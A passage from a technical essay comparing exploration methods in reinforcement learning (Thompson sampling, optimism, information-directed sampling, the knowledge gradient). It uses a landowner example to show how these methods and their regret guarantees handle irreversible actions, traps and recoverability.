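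In the third task, the controller assumes that the parameters drift, so its uncertainty grows back after each measurement. The cart passes through a region where one parameter matters, then stays in a region where only the other does. The dual controller let its estimate of the first parameter go out of date, while the bonus controller kept returning to update that estimate after it was no longer needed. The bonus controller's cost was nearly fifty times that of a controller that did not explore deliberately.

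The size of this failure depends on the bonus's weight. With a weight of zero, the controller would be certainty-equivalent and its loss would fall to 1.76. But no fixed weight can reflect that information can be gathered at a smaller loss later, or that it will soon be useless.

The cart can always move back, so these experiments don't test irreversible steps. But the experiments run as one unbroken trial, and Klenske and Hennig note that in such a trial the controller "cannot hope to be returned to known states". They accept that exploration bonuses and Thompson sampling can work well when the same task restarts many times.

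### Where optimism beats Thompson sampling

The experiments that most clearly favour optimism include restarts. In *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020) gave a simulated agent imaginary controls along with its real ones. At every step of a plan, the agent uses the imaginary controls to choose the most favourable outcome within the model's margin of error. It then carries out only the real actions.

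In one task, the agent had to swing a hanging pendulum upright. It received a reward only near the top and a penalty for using force. With no penalty, all the methods succeeded. With a high enough penalty, an agent that planned with average outcomes left the pendulum hanging, much as the open-loop owner leaves the land alone. Thompson sampling also failed, and only the optimistic agent reliably swung the pendulum up. Optimism also helped a simulated running robot learn faster, but made no difference in two simpler robot-arm tasks. The environment returned to a known state after every episode, so a failed attempt never removed a later option.

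The comparison with Thompson sampling is also limited by the approximate posterior. Curi and colleagues used five neural networks to approximate it, and their Thompson sampling agent used one of these for a whole episode. A single network might make optimistic predictions about one part of the task and pessimistic ones about another, while the optimistic agent could combine the optimistic predictions. They suspect that their posterior was too crude for Thompson sampling, so the result doesn't show that optimism would beat Thompson sampling with an exact posterior.

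Later methods combine the two approaches. In *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling*, Bayrooti, Ek and Prorok (2024) draw a reward from the upper part of its predicted distribution, then infer the next state that would go with it, to avoid imagining high rewards in states the agent could not reach. The most optimistic setting worked best in a difficult maze, but a moderate one worked best in a task where a robot had to visit valuable areas. They begin with little optimism and increase it as the model improves, because they found that "optimism guided by an inaccurate belief harms learning". If an agent took an irreversible step early, it would do so when the model is least reliable.

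Optimism can also make the results of an experiment easier to analyse. If two treatments work equally well, ordinary Thompson sampling may divide its trials between them very differently from one run to the next, which can invalidate the usual confidence intervals. In *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, Yan and Zhong (2026) prove that adding a bonus or widening the sampling distribution evens out the division, with a small increase in regret. They study a bandit, where every option remains available throughout.

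Xu, Wei and Chen (2026), in *OPSRL-SSP*, apply a method similar to BOSS to problems where an agent must reach a goal with the smallest total penalty. For each action in each state, the agent draws several possible transition rules from a deliberately widened posterior and plans with the most favourable one. Its regret grows at the best possible rate, apart from logarithmic factors. The earlier bound for posterior sampling on these problems was larger by a factor of the square root of the number of states, which is ten for 100 states. In simulations, the new method performed about as well as ordinary posterior sampling and the best optimistic algorithms. The proof assumes that some policy is certain to reach the goal from every state, which rules out traps, and each attempt restarts from the same point.

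## Do methods that score information directly value it correctly?

An exploration bonus is larger for actions the agent knows less about, so it can reward information that is useless or would arrive anyway. Information-directed sampling (IDS) measures how much the agent would learn from each action about which action is best, and weighs that against the reward the agent would give up by taking it. Russo and Van Roy (2017) developed the method for bandits in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*.

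### Regret per unit of information

IDS calculates two quantities for each action a. The first is expected regret, the reward the agent gives up this period by taking a instead of the best action A*, averaged over the posterior:

$$\Delta(a)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(A^*)-R(a)\big]$$

The second is information gain, g(a), the amount by which the agent expects its uncertainty about A* to fall after seeing the result of a. This uncertainty is the entropy of A*, $-\sum_a P(A^*=a)\ln P(A^*=a)$, which is zero when the agent is sure which action is best. When only two actions could be best and they are equally likely, the entropy is about 0.693 nats.

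The agent then picks the action, or the random mixture of actions π, with the lowest ratio of squared regret to information:

$$\Psi(\pi)=\frac{\Delta(\pi)^2}{g(\pi)}$$

Russo and Van Roy prove that the agent never needs to mix more than two actions.

Their example of a revealing action shows what the ratio adds. One of K actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. An extra action gives a reward of 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the winning action, so its reward identifies the winner. That reward is never more than a half, so the extra action is never the best one, and neither Thompson sampling nor an optimistic agent ever takes it. Both methods try the K actions one by one, and with K = 100 they waste about 50 tries on average. IDS gives the revealing action a ratio of about 0.2 and each of the others about 17.5, so it takes the revealing action once and identifies the winner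 at a loss of less than 1.

*Information-Directed Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, 2026) tests a similar case, in which earlier data have left the agent almost sure of the right action. A default action gives a reward of 1. A second action usually gives 0.2, but gives 2 in a rare mode that has probability 0.0066. A probe reveals the mode and gives 0.15 less than the best action in either mode. Over 500 steps, IDS probes once and loses 0.15. Thompson sampling loses 1.79, and an optimistic agent always takes the default action and loses 3.31.

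IDS also does well on ordinary bandits. In Russo and Van Roy's simulations with ten arms and 1,000 pulls, it had an average regret of 18.0, the lowest of the seven methods they compared.

The IDS score counts only information about the best action, which can avoid needless exploration. Russo and Van Roy imagine a shop that can display any number of products to a customer who will pick a favourite. The best display is always the full range. An agent rewarded for learning the customer's whole ranking would still remove the favourite to find out what comes second. IDS would not, because the best display is already known.

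### The same news, with and without a use for it

In the land example at p = 0.6, developing is best if conditions are good and waiting is best if they are bad. The owner therefore starts with 0.673 nats of uncertainty about the best action. The news removes all of this uncertainty before the second period, whether or not the owner has developed.

Developing gives up 6 in the first period if conditions are bad, for an expected regret of 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. Waiting gives up 5 if conditions are good, for an expected regret of 0.6 × 5 = 3.0.

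| p = 0.6 | Information (nats) | One-period regret | Ratio | Two-period regret | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 0.673 | 2.4 | 8.6 | 4.8 | 34.2 |
| Wait, then follow the news | 0.673 | 3.0 | 13.4 | 3.0 | 13.4 |

With one-period regret, as in a bandit, IDS develops, which is the wrong choice.

Since the information is the same for both actions, only regret affects the choice. Developing has the lower one-period regret when 6(1 − p) is less than 5p, or when p is above 6/11, which is also the open-loop owner's threshold. Unlike Thompson sampling and optimism, IDS responds to the size of a possible loss. If bad conditions cost 600 instead of 6, the regret of developing rises to 240 and the owner waits. But the quasi-option value of 2.4 has no effect on the decision.

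An owner who waits and an owner who develops both gain the same 0.673 nats of information, but only the one who waited can still use it. Entropy depends only on the owner's beliefs, so it doesn't reflect how development changes what the owner can do.

This distinction hardly matters in a bandit, since every arm stays available. Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, suggest that problems where actions change the environment need "a different definition of information gain". Changing the regret term in the ratio can also fix the land example.

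### Counting regret over the whole plan

An owner who knew the conditions from the start would earn 10 if they were good and 0 if they were bad, or 6 on average. Developing at once earns 1.2, so its regret over both periods is 4.8. Waiting and then following the news earns 3.0, so its regret is also 3.0, and the ratio now favours waiting.

The regret of developing has risen by 2.4, the second-period loss that an owner who waited would avoid. The regret of waiting hasn't changed, because an owner who waits makes the right choice in the second period.

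The same change lets IDS pay to keep an option open. In the earlier variant where the owner must pay 0.1 to keep the plot, Thompson sampling never pays. Keeping the plot has a whole-plan regret of 3.1, compared with 4.8 for developing it and 6 for giving it up. All three actions give the same information, so IDS chooses the one with the lowest regret, which is to pay the fee and keep the plot.

In their tutorial on Thompson sampling, Russo and colleagues describe how to treat planning as a bandit problem, with an entire episode as one period and a complete policy as one arm. In the land example, each policy has to include reactions to the news. Using fixed action sequences as arms would repeat the open-loop mistake.

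The difficulty is the number of arms. The landowner has only five plans: develop now, or wait and choose one of two actions for each of two possible reports. With ten successive choices between two actions, and two possible observations after each, a plan must specify an action at 1,023 decision points, so there are 2^1,023 plans, a number with 308 digits.

The adaptive plan with the lowest expected regret is also the one with the highest expected return, so finding it means solving the Bayes-adaptive problem that the shortcut was supposed to avoid. Dividing by information makes the problem harder because the ratio for a plan isn't the sum of the ratios for its steps, so a planner can't simply work backwards from the end with the Bellman equation.

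### Versions for reinforcement learning

In *Regret Bounds for Information-Directed Reinforcement Learning*, Hao and Lattimore (2022) measure regret over the whole episode and allow policies that depend on everything the agent has observed so far in it. The basic version of their method would therefore wait in the land example, but they warn that its computing time might grow exponentially with the number of states and the episode length.

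They also offer a cheaper version, which maximises a sum:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{return of }\pi\big]+\lambda\times\text{information from }\pi$$

Under their assumptions, this is equivalent to planning in the mean MDP with an added reward for informative steps, which an ordinary planner can do. One assumption is that what the agent learns at one step of an episode gives no information about the unknown transitions at later steps, so the agent has no reason to revise its plan before the episode ends.

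The land example breaks this assumption, because the same unknown conditions determine the payoff in both periods. A planner that used the mean MDP anyway would value developing at 1.2 and waiting at 0.6. The news would add an equal bonus to each, so the owner would develop. Using the mean MDP makes the method tractable, but it leaves out the owner's ability to react to the news, which is what made waiting worthwhile.

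Both versions treat the whole environment as the learning target, which makes computation easier but can reward the agent for gaining irrelevant information, as in the shop example. Hao and Lattimore construct a simplified target that leaves out detail the agent doesn't need, but they describe the search for it as inefficient.

Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, score one step at a time but count its later consequences. Their regret for an action is the shortfall

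$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)\big],$$

where V* is the best value obtainable in the true environment, and Q* is the value of taking action a and then acting perfectly. In the land example, developing has a shortfall of 12 if conditions are bad, or 4.8 on average. Waiting has a shortfall of 5 if they are good, or 3.0 on average. This gives the right answer without a search over whole plans.

But ranking actions by this shortfall alone gives the same order as QMDP, because the average of V* is the same for every action. If no news ever comes, the shortfall of waiting stays at 3.0, although its true two-period regret rises to 5.4.

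The information term in the ratio could correct this by giving waiting a score of zero, since waiting teaches the owner nothing. Value-IDS, a practical version by Lu and colleagues, doesn't do this because it scores information as if the agent were about to observe Q*, the long-run value of the action. In the land problem with no final period and a discount factor of 0.95, value-IDS gives waiting the same information score as developing. The shortfall is 3 for waiting and 48 for developing, so the owner waits forever, as under QMDP.

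The same pretence is useful when informative states are several steps away. Lu and colleagues analyse a chain in which the agent must turn down a series of known rewards to discover an unknown one at the end. The early steps reveal nothing, so a one-step score without the pretence gives them no credit for information. Value-IDS credits each step towards the end, and its regret does not grow exponentially, as it does with undirected random exploration. The environment restarts after each attempt, so going the wrong way wastes one episode.

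Chen's practical version for simulated robots also uses a step-by-step shortfall. It estimates values with ten neural networks and treats their disagreement as a measure of available information. It had the highest combined score on six movement tasks, 648.9 against 633.2 for the best rival, and came first on four. These results show that the method can work with rough estimates, but the tasks don't test whether the agent would preserve an option it could permanently lose.

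*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* proposes using one language model to score each action's expected regret and another to score its immediate information gain. A landowner using this template would develop the land if the first model counted one period of regret and wait if it counted both periods. The wording of the first model's prompt could therefore determine whether the agent takes an irreversible step.

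### Paying for information that comes too late

A change in the regret measure doesn't remove every mistake. Return to the ten-period land problem at p = 0.5, in which only development reveals the conditions. Suppose the information score is accurate, so waiting earns no credit for information:

| Ten periods, p = 0.5 | One-period regret | Step-by-step shortfall | Whole-plan regret | Bayes-optimal |
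|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to undo | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Impossible to undo | −5 | −2.7 | −0.5 | 0 |

When the owner can undo development, all three versions try it immediately and get the best possible return, so they avoid the open-loop owner's mistake of not experimenting.

When development is permanent, the information it brings comes too late to use. The version with one-period regret still develops immediately because only developing brings information, even though developing has a regret of 3 and waiting has a regret of 2.5.

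The step-by-step version sees that developing could lose 6 in each of ten periods, so its shortfall is 30, against 2.5 for waiting. In a choice like this, the ratio is lowest when the owner takes the informative action with probability

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{uninformative}}}{\Delta_{\text{informative}}-\Delta_{\text{uninformative}}},$$

or always, if this exceeds 1. Here it comes to 2.5/27.5, or about 9%. The probability rises as fewer periods remain, and an owner who reaches the last period develops for certain.

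The formula doesn't contain the amount of information. Any positive amount gives the same answer, even if the owner could never use it.

The whole-plan version does the least harm, but it still plans to develop in the last period. Never developing has positive regret and brings no information, so its ratio is infinite. Developing at the end loses only 0.5 on average and resolves the question, so its ratio is finite. This would make sense if the owner had another plot with the same conditions. With only one plot, the answer arrives after the last decision, so the owner loses 0.5 on average for information they can't use.

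### The knowledge gradient

The knowledge gradient scores an observation by how much it would improve the next decision. Let $\mu_a$ be the average reward of action a under today's posterior, and let $V_t$ be the highest of these averages. The value of the observation that action a brings is

$$v_a=\mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}\mid a\big]-V_t.$$

With $T$ periods, the agent chooses the action with the highest $\mu_a+(T-t)\,v_a$. It multiplies $v_a$ by $T-t$ because it can use the improved choice in every remaining period.

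In the two-period land example at p = 0.6, the best average payoff today is 0.6. An owner who can choose freely after the news expects 3.0, so the news improves the next decision by 2.4. The outcome depends on which options the calculation allows after development:

| p = 0.6 | All options assumed open | Only options really open |
|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 0.6 + 2.4 = 3.0 | 0.6 + 0 = 0.6 |
| Wait | 0 + 2.4 = 2.4 | 0 + 2.4 = 2.4 |

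The bandit formula is based on the assumption that every action will remain available, so the owner develops. If the next decision is limited to the options that are still open, the owner doesn't develop. An owner who has already developed gets the same news but can't use it to make a better decision, so the news scores zero.

With this restriction, the knowledge gradient distinguishes having information from being able to use it. It gives the news after waiting a score of 2.4, which is the quasi-option value. This score is exact here because only one decision remains after the news.

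When more decisions remain, the method can leave out the value of evidence that has to accumulate. Russo and Van Roy give an example with two arms. The agent knows that the first arm pays 1 with probability 1/2. The second pays 1 with probability 3/4 if it is good and 1/4 if it is bad, and the agent assigns probability p₀ to it being good.

Suppose p₀ = 0.2. The second arm then has an average payout of 0.35. One success would raise this to about 0.46, which is still below 0.5, so no single result can change the agent's next choice. The knowledge gradient therefore gives the observation a value of zero, and the agent pulls the first arm. It learns nothing from that pull, so it repeats the same choice and never tries the second arm, even though two successes in a row would have raised that arm's average to about 0.60, above 0.5.

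The same happens whenever p₀ is at most 1/4. Expected regret over T pulls is (p₀/4)T, which is 50 when p₀ = 0.2 and T = 1,000. IDS assigns some value to even a small shift in belief, so by the formula above, it would try the second arm with probability 1/3 on the first pull.

IDS has a related problem when the first piece of evidence doesn't shift beliefs. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) describes an arm that reveals the best action if the agent samples it twice, but the first sample alone reveals nothing. A method that scores only the next observation gives that first sample no information value.

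In the land example, such a gap can lead to an irreversible mistake. Suppose there are ten periods, p = 0.6, and the news arrives in two reports, one before the second period and one before the third. Neither report is informative without the other. Waiting for both and then developing if conditions are good is worth 0.6 × 5 × 8 = 24, while developing at once is worth 6. The knowledge gradient gives the first report a value of zero even when it correctly tracks which options are open. It therefore scores developing at 0.6 and waiting at 0, so an owner who follows it develops before either report arrives.

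A modified version, KG*, accounts for repeating the same action many times, which handles the two-armed case. It doesn't help when the agent needs to combine different observations. In another example from Russo and Van Roy, one of d projects pays 1. The agent can back any group of projects, dividing its stake equally, or take a safe payment of 0.5. Backing half the projects would rule out half the candidates, but the agent would still prefer the safe payment afterwards, so both forms of the knowledge gradient give this test no value. An agent using either form tests projects one at a time instead. With 1,024 projects, that takes about 512 tries on average, while IDS finds the right project in ten.

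### When time is short

Russo and Van Roy designed IDS for long problems, in which the agent has plenty of time to use what it learns. They write that such methods are "not geared towards problems where time preference plays an important role". They name the knowledge gradient as an exception, because it can account for a discount factor.

The IDS ratio includes neither a discount factor nor the number of periods left. In Chen's rare-mode example, the probe loses 0.15 once, while staying with the default for 500 steps loses about 3.3 on average. With ten steps left, staying with the default would lose 0.066, less than the probe. Chen's version of IDS would still probe, because it rules out any action that has some regret and provides no information.

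Hirling and colleagues add discounting to the information score and compare the result with the exact optimum. In their simplest hard case, the agent chooses between a fair coin and a second coin that may win more or less often. The usual squared ratio makes the agent too greedy, so it settles for the fair coin at beliefs where the optimal agent would keep testing the other. Giving information more weight brings the agent closer to the optimum in most of their problems but makes it explore too much in some. The best weight depends on the coins and the discount factor.

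An agent that chooses the fair coin too early never goes back to the other coin, even though that coin remains available. Tossing the fair coin reveals nothing about the other one, so the agent's beliefs never change.

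## Why do the performance guarantees not rule these mistakes out?

Theorems bound the regret of Thompson sampling and its alternatives over a whole run. These theorems are consistent with the losses in the land example because they assume either that the environment restarts or that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

### Guarantees for repeated episodes

One of the strongest theorems dates from September 2026. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, study PSRL, the version of Thompson sampling that keeps one sampled environment for a whole episode. The environment has S states and A actions. The agent plays K episodes of H steps each, and every step brings a reward between 0 and 1. They prove that under any prior, the expected regret over all K episodes is at most of the order of

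$$\sqrt{SAH^3K}+S^2AH^2,$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The expectation includes an average over the prior. The first term dominates when K is large, and for the hardest priors no algorithm can make regret grow more slowly. This is why they call PSRL "minimax optimal". The bound that Osband and colleagues proved in 2013 was larger by a factor of √S.

Since K, the number of episodes, is under a square root, the average regret per episode falls towards zero as K grows. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, the formula limits the average loss to 6 per episode over 10,000 episodes and 0.24 over a million. No episode can lose more than 10 anyway, so for runs shorter than about 5,500 episodes the formula adds no further limit on the average loss.

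The proof starts from the fact that, given everything the agent has seen, the environment it samples and the true environment have the same probability distribution. The best achievable return is therefore the same in both on average, so expected regret equals how much worse the agent's policy is expected to do in the true environment than in the sampled one. The policy can only do worse if the sample was wrong about something the agent then encounters, so each shortfall tends to produce data that make later ones less likely.

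The agent can use those data because every episode starts from the same state. Suppose the two-period land problem repeats under the same conditions, with the plot undeveloped at the start of each episode. At p = 0.6, an owner who knew the conditions would average 6 per episode, and a PSRL owner earns 0.72 in the first. The regret is 5.28 in that episode and zero in all later ones, so it averages about 0.05 over 100 episodes. Development is still irreversible within an episode, but the restart undoes it. An owner with one plot and one episode has the same regret, with no later episodes to lower the average.

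The bound also grows with the range of possible rewards. If bad conditions give a reward of −600 per period instead of −6, the gap between the best and worst reward grows from 11 to 605. The theorem still holds, but its bound becomes 55 times as large. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) points out that standard analyses assume a limit on the expected regret from any single action, and that this limit allows the agent to explore without regard to risk. The paper drops this assumption to model irreparable harm, and proves two impossibility results about when caution is necessary and how much it can achieve.

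Restarts are just as important in newer work on physical control. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (Flynn, Watson and colleagues, 2026) proves a regret bound for PSRL with continuous states and actions, but again each episode begins from a freshly drawn starting state.

### Guarantees for a single run

If the environment never restarts, the guarantees usually assume instead that the MDP is communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. Regret bounds then grow with the diameter, the expected time for the quickest route between the two states that are furthest apart. If some state can't be reached from another, the diameter is infinite and the bound places no limit on regret.

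In *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018) present an optimistic algorithm that they describe as efficient in any finite MDP. Despite that broad description, the algorithm addresses the problem of unreachable states, not traps. A designer's list of states often includes some that the agent can never reach, such as an arrangement of bricks in the video game Breakout that play cannot produce. Earlier optimistic algorithms keep trying to reach these states, because an unseen state might hold the largest possible reward. The new algorithm gradually stops trying to reach them.

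Fruit and colleagues still assume that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach, which they note is automatically true of tasks with resets. The landowner can develop a plot but can't return it to its undeveloped state, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

According to *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), all earlier guarantees of this kind for MDPs rely on restrictive assumptions, such as resets or communicating states. An example in Leike (2016), *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, shows why some assumption is necessary. An agent must choose between two actions, one leading to "heaven", a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other to "hell", a reward of 0 forever. It can't find out which is which before it chooses. Whichever action it picks, there is a possible environment in which that action leads to hell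 and the agent loses 1 at every step. If it tosses a coin, it loses an average of 1/2 per step in both environments. Every possible algorithm therefore has regret that grows in proportion to time in at least one of the two environments.

### Recoverability

Leike and colleagues prove two results about Thompson sampling in a single run without resets, and only one of them assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes. In both, the agent has a countable list of candidate environments, which must include the true one, and the environments need not be MDPs.

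Write $V^*_\mu(h_t)$ for the best value the agent could still obtain in the true environment μ after history $h_t$, and $V^\pi_\mu(h_t)$ for the value of its actual policy π. Both are discounted and scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1. A policy is asymptotically optimal in mean if

$$\mathbb{E}^\pi_\mu\big[V^*_\mu(h_t)-V^\pi_\mu(h_t)\big]\to 0.$$

Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling has this property in every environment on the list. Leike's thesis gives the intuition. If a sampled environment predicts too much reward, the agent acts on it, earns less than predicted, and lowers its probability. An environment that predicts too little reward loses probability when the agent follows a better sample and earns more than that environment predicted. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes.

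Their second result is that regret is sublinear, so that the average regret per step goes to zero. This requires a recoverability assumption:

$$\sup_\pi\Big|\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}_\mu\big[V^*_\mu(h_t)\big]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu\big[V^*_\mu(h_t)\big]\Big|\to 0.$$

Recoverability is defined by comparing an agent that has acted optimally up to time t with one that has acted as badly as possible, when both act optimally from then on. The environment is recoverable if the difference in their expected future reward shrinks to zero as t grows.

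The proof needs this because the two standards measure loss from different starting points. Regret compares the agent with one that acted optimally from the beginning. Asymptotic optimality compares it with the best it can still do from where it is now. The difference between the two is easy to see if one splits the agent's shortfall into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}_\mu[V^*_\mu]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu[V^\pi_\mu]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}_\mu[V^*_\mu]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu[V^*_\mu]}_{\text{being in a worse position}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu[V^*_\mu]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu[V^\pi_\mu]}_{\text{acting badly from there}}$$

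The first part vanishes because of recoverability, and the second because of asymptotic optimality. The rest of the proof converts discounted values into a plain sum of rewards, which works if the agent's effective horizon grows more slowly than time.

If an owner has developed land under bad conditions and there is no final period, the owner can do nothing better from then on, so the second part is zero. The first part is 6 per period forever.

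Recoverability requires more than the ability to undo a mistake. Suppose the owner can undo development, but doing so takes one more period at −6. With a discount factor of 0.95, the next period always carries 5% of the total weight, so the setback stays at 0.3 on the scaled measure instead of shrinking to zero. Leike and colleagues therefore point to discount functions under which the agent looks further ahead over time, so that a delay of fixed length matters less and less.

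### Optimal in a trap

Leike and colleagues warn that asymptotic optimality "provides no incentive to the agent to avoid traps". Once an agent is in a trap, all its actions are equally bad, so whatever it does counts as optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent even has to explore the traps, because one might contain something valuable.

For example, the earlier landowner who gets no news, with p = 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.95, eventually develops the land under Thompson sampling.

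| p = 0.01, no news | Never develops (Bayes-optimal) | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Average discounted return | 0 | −20 |
| Long-run regret per period, good conditions | 5 | 0 |
| Long-run regret per period, bad conditions | 0 | 6 |
| Asymptotically optimal? | No | Yes |

The Bayes-optimal owner fails the test because developing would have been worthwhile in one case in a hundred. The Thompson sampling owner passes whether or not developing was worthwhile, because an owner who has already developed has no better action left.

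Any other asymptotically optimal owner would also be certain to develop eventually, even under bad conditions. Asymptotic optimality requires it to develop eventually if conditions are good, and it can't tell good conditions from bad ones until it does. This would still be true if good conditions had a probability of one in a million, or if bad ones cost 600 per period.

### Trying everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a much more general version of this argument. They consider agents that must become optimal in every environment a computer could simulate, with no restarts. Their main theorem uses strong asymptotic optimality, which requires the gap between the best value and the agent's value to go to zero with probability 1. The theorem also assumes that the true environment contains no heaven,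 meaning that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever.

Under these conditions, any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is accessible if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some fixed plan would cause the event with at least some minimum probability ε. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent will either be destroyed or become what Cohen and colleagues call incapacitated, meaning that it loses the ability to destroy itself.

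The proof first shows that the agent must try every plan infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. Suppose it tried some plan only five times. Another environment could be identical to the real one except that the sixth attempt brings maximal reward forever. The agent would see the same things in both environments, so it would never make the sixth attempt in either. It would therefore miss that reward forever in the second environment, which contradicts the requirement that it become optimal in every environment.

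As with repeated draws in Thompson sampling, the risk accumulates with each attempt. Each attempt at a destructive plan succeeds with probability at least ε, so the chance of surviving goes to zero as the attempts continue.

Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents whose gap goes to zero only when averaged over time. They count Thompson sampling among these agents. Leike and colleagues had left that question open and proved a different property, optimality in mean. In the land example, optimality in mean alone is enough to make the owner develop.

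The theorem doesn't specify when the agent will be destroyed, and this could be so far in the future that discounting makes it almost irrelevant. Being "incapacitated" can also be harmless, as with the chess program Cohen and colleagues mention, which has no way of destroying itself. But they argue that an advanced agent acting in the real world would lose a great deal of ability if it could no longer bring about its own destruction.

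The result also depends on requiring the agent to succeed in every computable environment, however far-fetched. One author wondered as a child whether jumping from high up would let him fly. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump, because it must also succeed in environments where jumping would let it fly.

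### When the Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring

A Bayes-optimal agent doesn't have to jump, since it can decide that the chance of flying is too small to justify the risk. But it isn't guaranteed to ever become optimal in the true environment. Leike's thesis reports Laurent Orseau's theorem that if the agent considers all computable environments, it permanently falls short in at least one of them. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", in which the agent eventually settles for what it has and fails to notice if something better becomes available later.

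In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. A second gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that the date never comes. The discount factor is 0.9. At the start, the second action has a 25% chance of working already, and trying it once is worth 0.5875 on the scaled measure, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. So a Bayes-optimal agent must explore early on. Suppose it tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the action will ever work is now 1/103, and another attempt is worth at most 0.455. Since this is less than 0.5, the agent goes back to the first action for good. If the second action starts working at step 200, the agent will never find out and will earn half of what it could from then on.

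That agent has a reasonable prior and is unlucky, but an agent with a bad prior can be stuck from the beginning. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, an idealised agent that is Bayes-optimal under a prior giving some probability to every computable environment. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" that favours an environment which behaves normally as long as the agent follows a particular policy, but gives the agent zero reward forever if it ever deviates.

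For example, suppose the agent gives this environment a probability of 10/11. It then expects any departure from the policy to lead to hell with probability 10/11, so departing is worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09. The agent therefore sticks to the policy as long as it expects the policy to yield more than 0.1. While it obeys, the threatening environment and the ordinary ones predict exactly the same observations, so it never gets evidence against the threat and the probability stays at 10/11.

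The policy can be very poor. In an example from Leike's thesis, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make it follow a rule that gets only every third bit right, while random guessing would get half right.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats an earlier proposal to fix this by adding exploration, for instance through Thompson sampling. Suppose leaving the policy is optimal in every environment without the threat. A Thompson sampling agent then has a 1/11 chance of drawing one of these environments each time, so it leaves after 11 draws on average. Leaving takes it to something better if the threat is empty, but to hell just as quickly if the threat is real, and it could not have observed anything beforehand that would distinguish the two cases.

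In some environments without traps, this conflict disappears. Leike's thesis gives a result by Hutter that a Bayes-optimal agent becomes asymptotically optimal if all its candidate environments are finite MDPs in which it can always return to every state, and if its horizon keeps growing. The agent can then explore everything from scratch, because this takes up a vanishing share of its horizon. If the horizon stays fixed, a dogmatic prior can still keep the agent from becoming asymptotically optimal.

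### Choosing between the standards

Sublinear regret is no basis for choosing between the two landowners, because neither achieves it under both good and bad conditions. One loses 5 per period if conditions are good, and the other loses 6 per period if they are bad. No third owner can achieve it in both cases either, because the evidence before development is the same in each.

One could instead minimize worst-case regret. An owner who develops at the start with probability x has an average regret of 5(1 − x) per period under good conditions and 6x under bad ones. The larger of the two is smallest when x = 5/11, so this owner would develop with a probability of about 45%, whether the probability of good conditions was 99% or 1%. At 1%, the owner would lose about 2.7 per period on average, while leaving the land alone would lose nothing.

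Averaging regret over the prior takes the probabilities into account again. Never developing then has a regret of 0.05 per period, while Thompson sampling's approaches 5.94. This ranking is sensible, but it is the same as ranking policies by expected reward, because each policy is compared with the same informed owner's earnings. It therefore depends on the prior as much as Bayes-optimality does. A theorem about regret's order of growth wouldn't distinguish the two policies, because both regrets grow in proportion to time.

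The prior is least reliable where a trap is possible, because the agent can't test it without taking the irreversible step. If no news will arrive, a landowner who starts at p = 0.5 never develops the land, and one who starts at p = 0.6 develops it immediately. Both choices are Bayes-optimal, but the first owner never learns whether development would have paid, and the second learns only after it can't be undone. Neither can correct a mistaken prior by trial, so they would need outside information, such as a survey of the land or advice from someone who knows it.

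## Can an explicit preservation term restore what the shortcut lost?

Regret guarantees don't stop an agent from closing an option too early, so a designer might add a preservation term, which directly rewards the agent for keeping options open or penalizes it for closing them. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) describes two ways to recover a Bellman equation when a problem lacks one, which are to add something to the state or to alter the return. Bayes-adaptive planning adds beliefs to the state, while a preservation term alters the return. The designer hopes that a planner which ignores its future beliefs will then choose as if it had taken them into account.

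### Paying the landowner to wait

Suppose the owner in the two-period land example counts an imaginary bonus λ for leaving the land alone in the first period. As before, the news arrives before the second period. The table shows how much real return each owner gives up on average compared with the Bayes-optimal owner.

| Planner | Bonus λ | p = 0.6 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open loop | none | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
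| Open loop | quasi-option value at p | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open loop | 2.4 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Thompson sampling | none, or 2.4 | 1.08 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Thompson sampling | above 5 | 0 | 0.75 | 3.3 |
| Optimist | none, or 2.4 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimist | above 5 | 0 | 0.75 | 3.3 |
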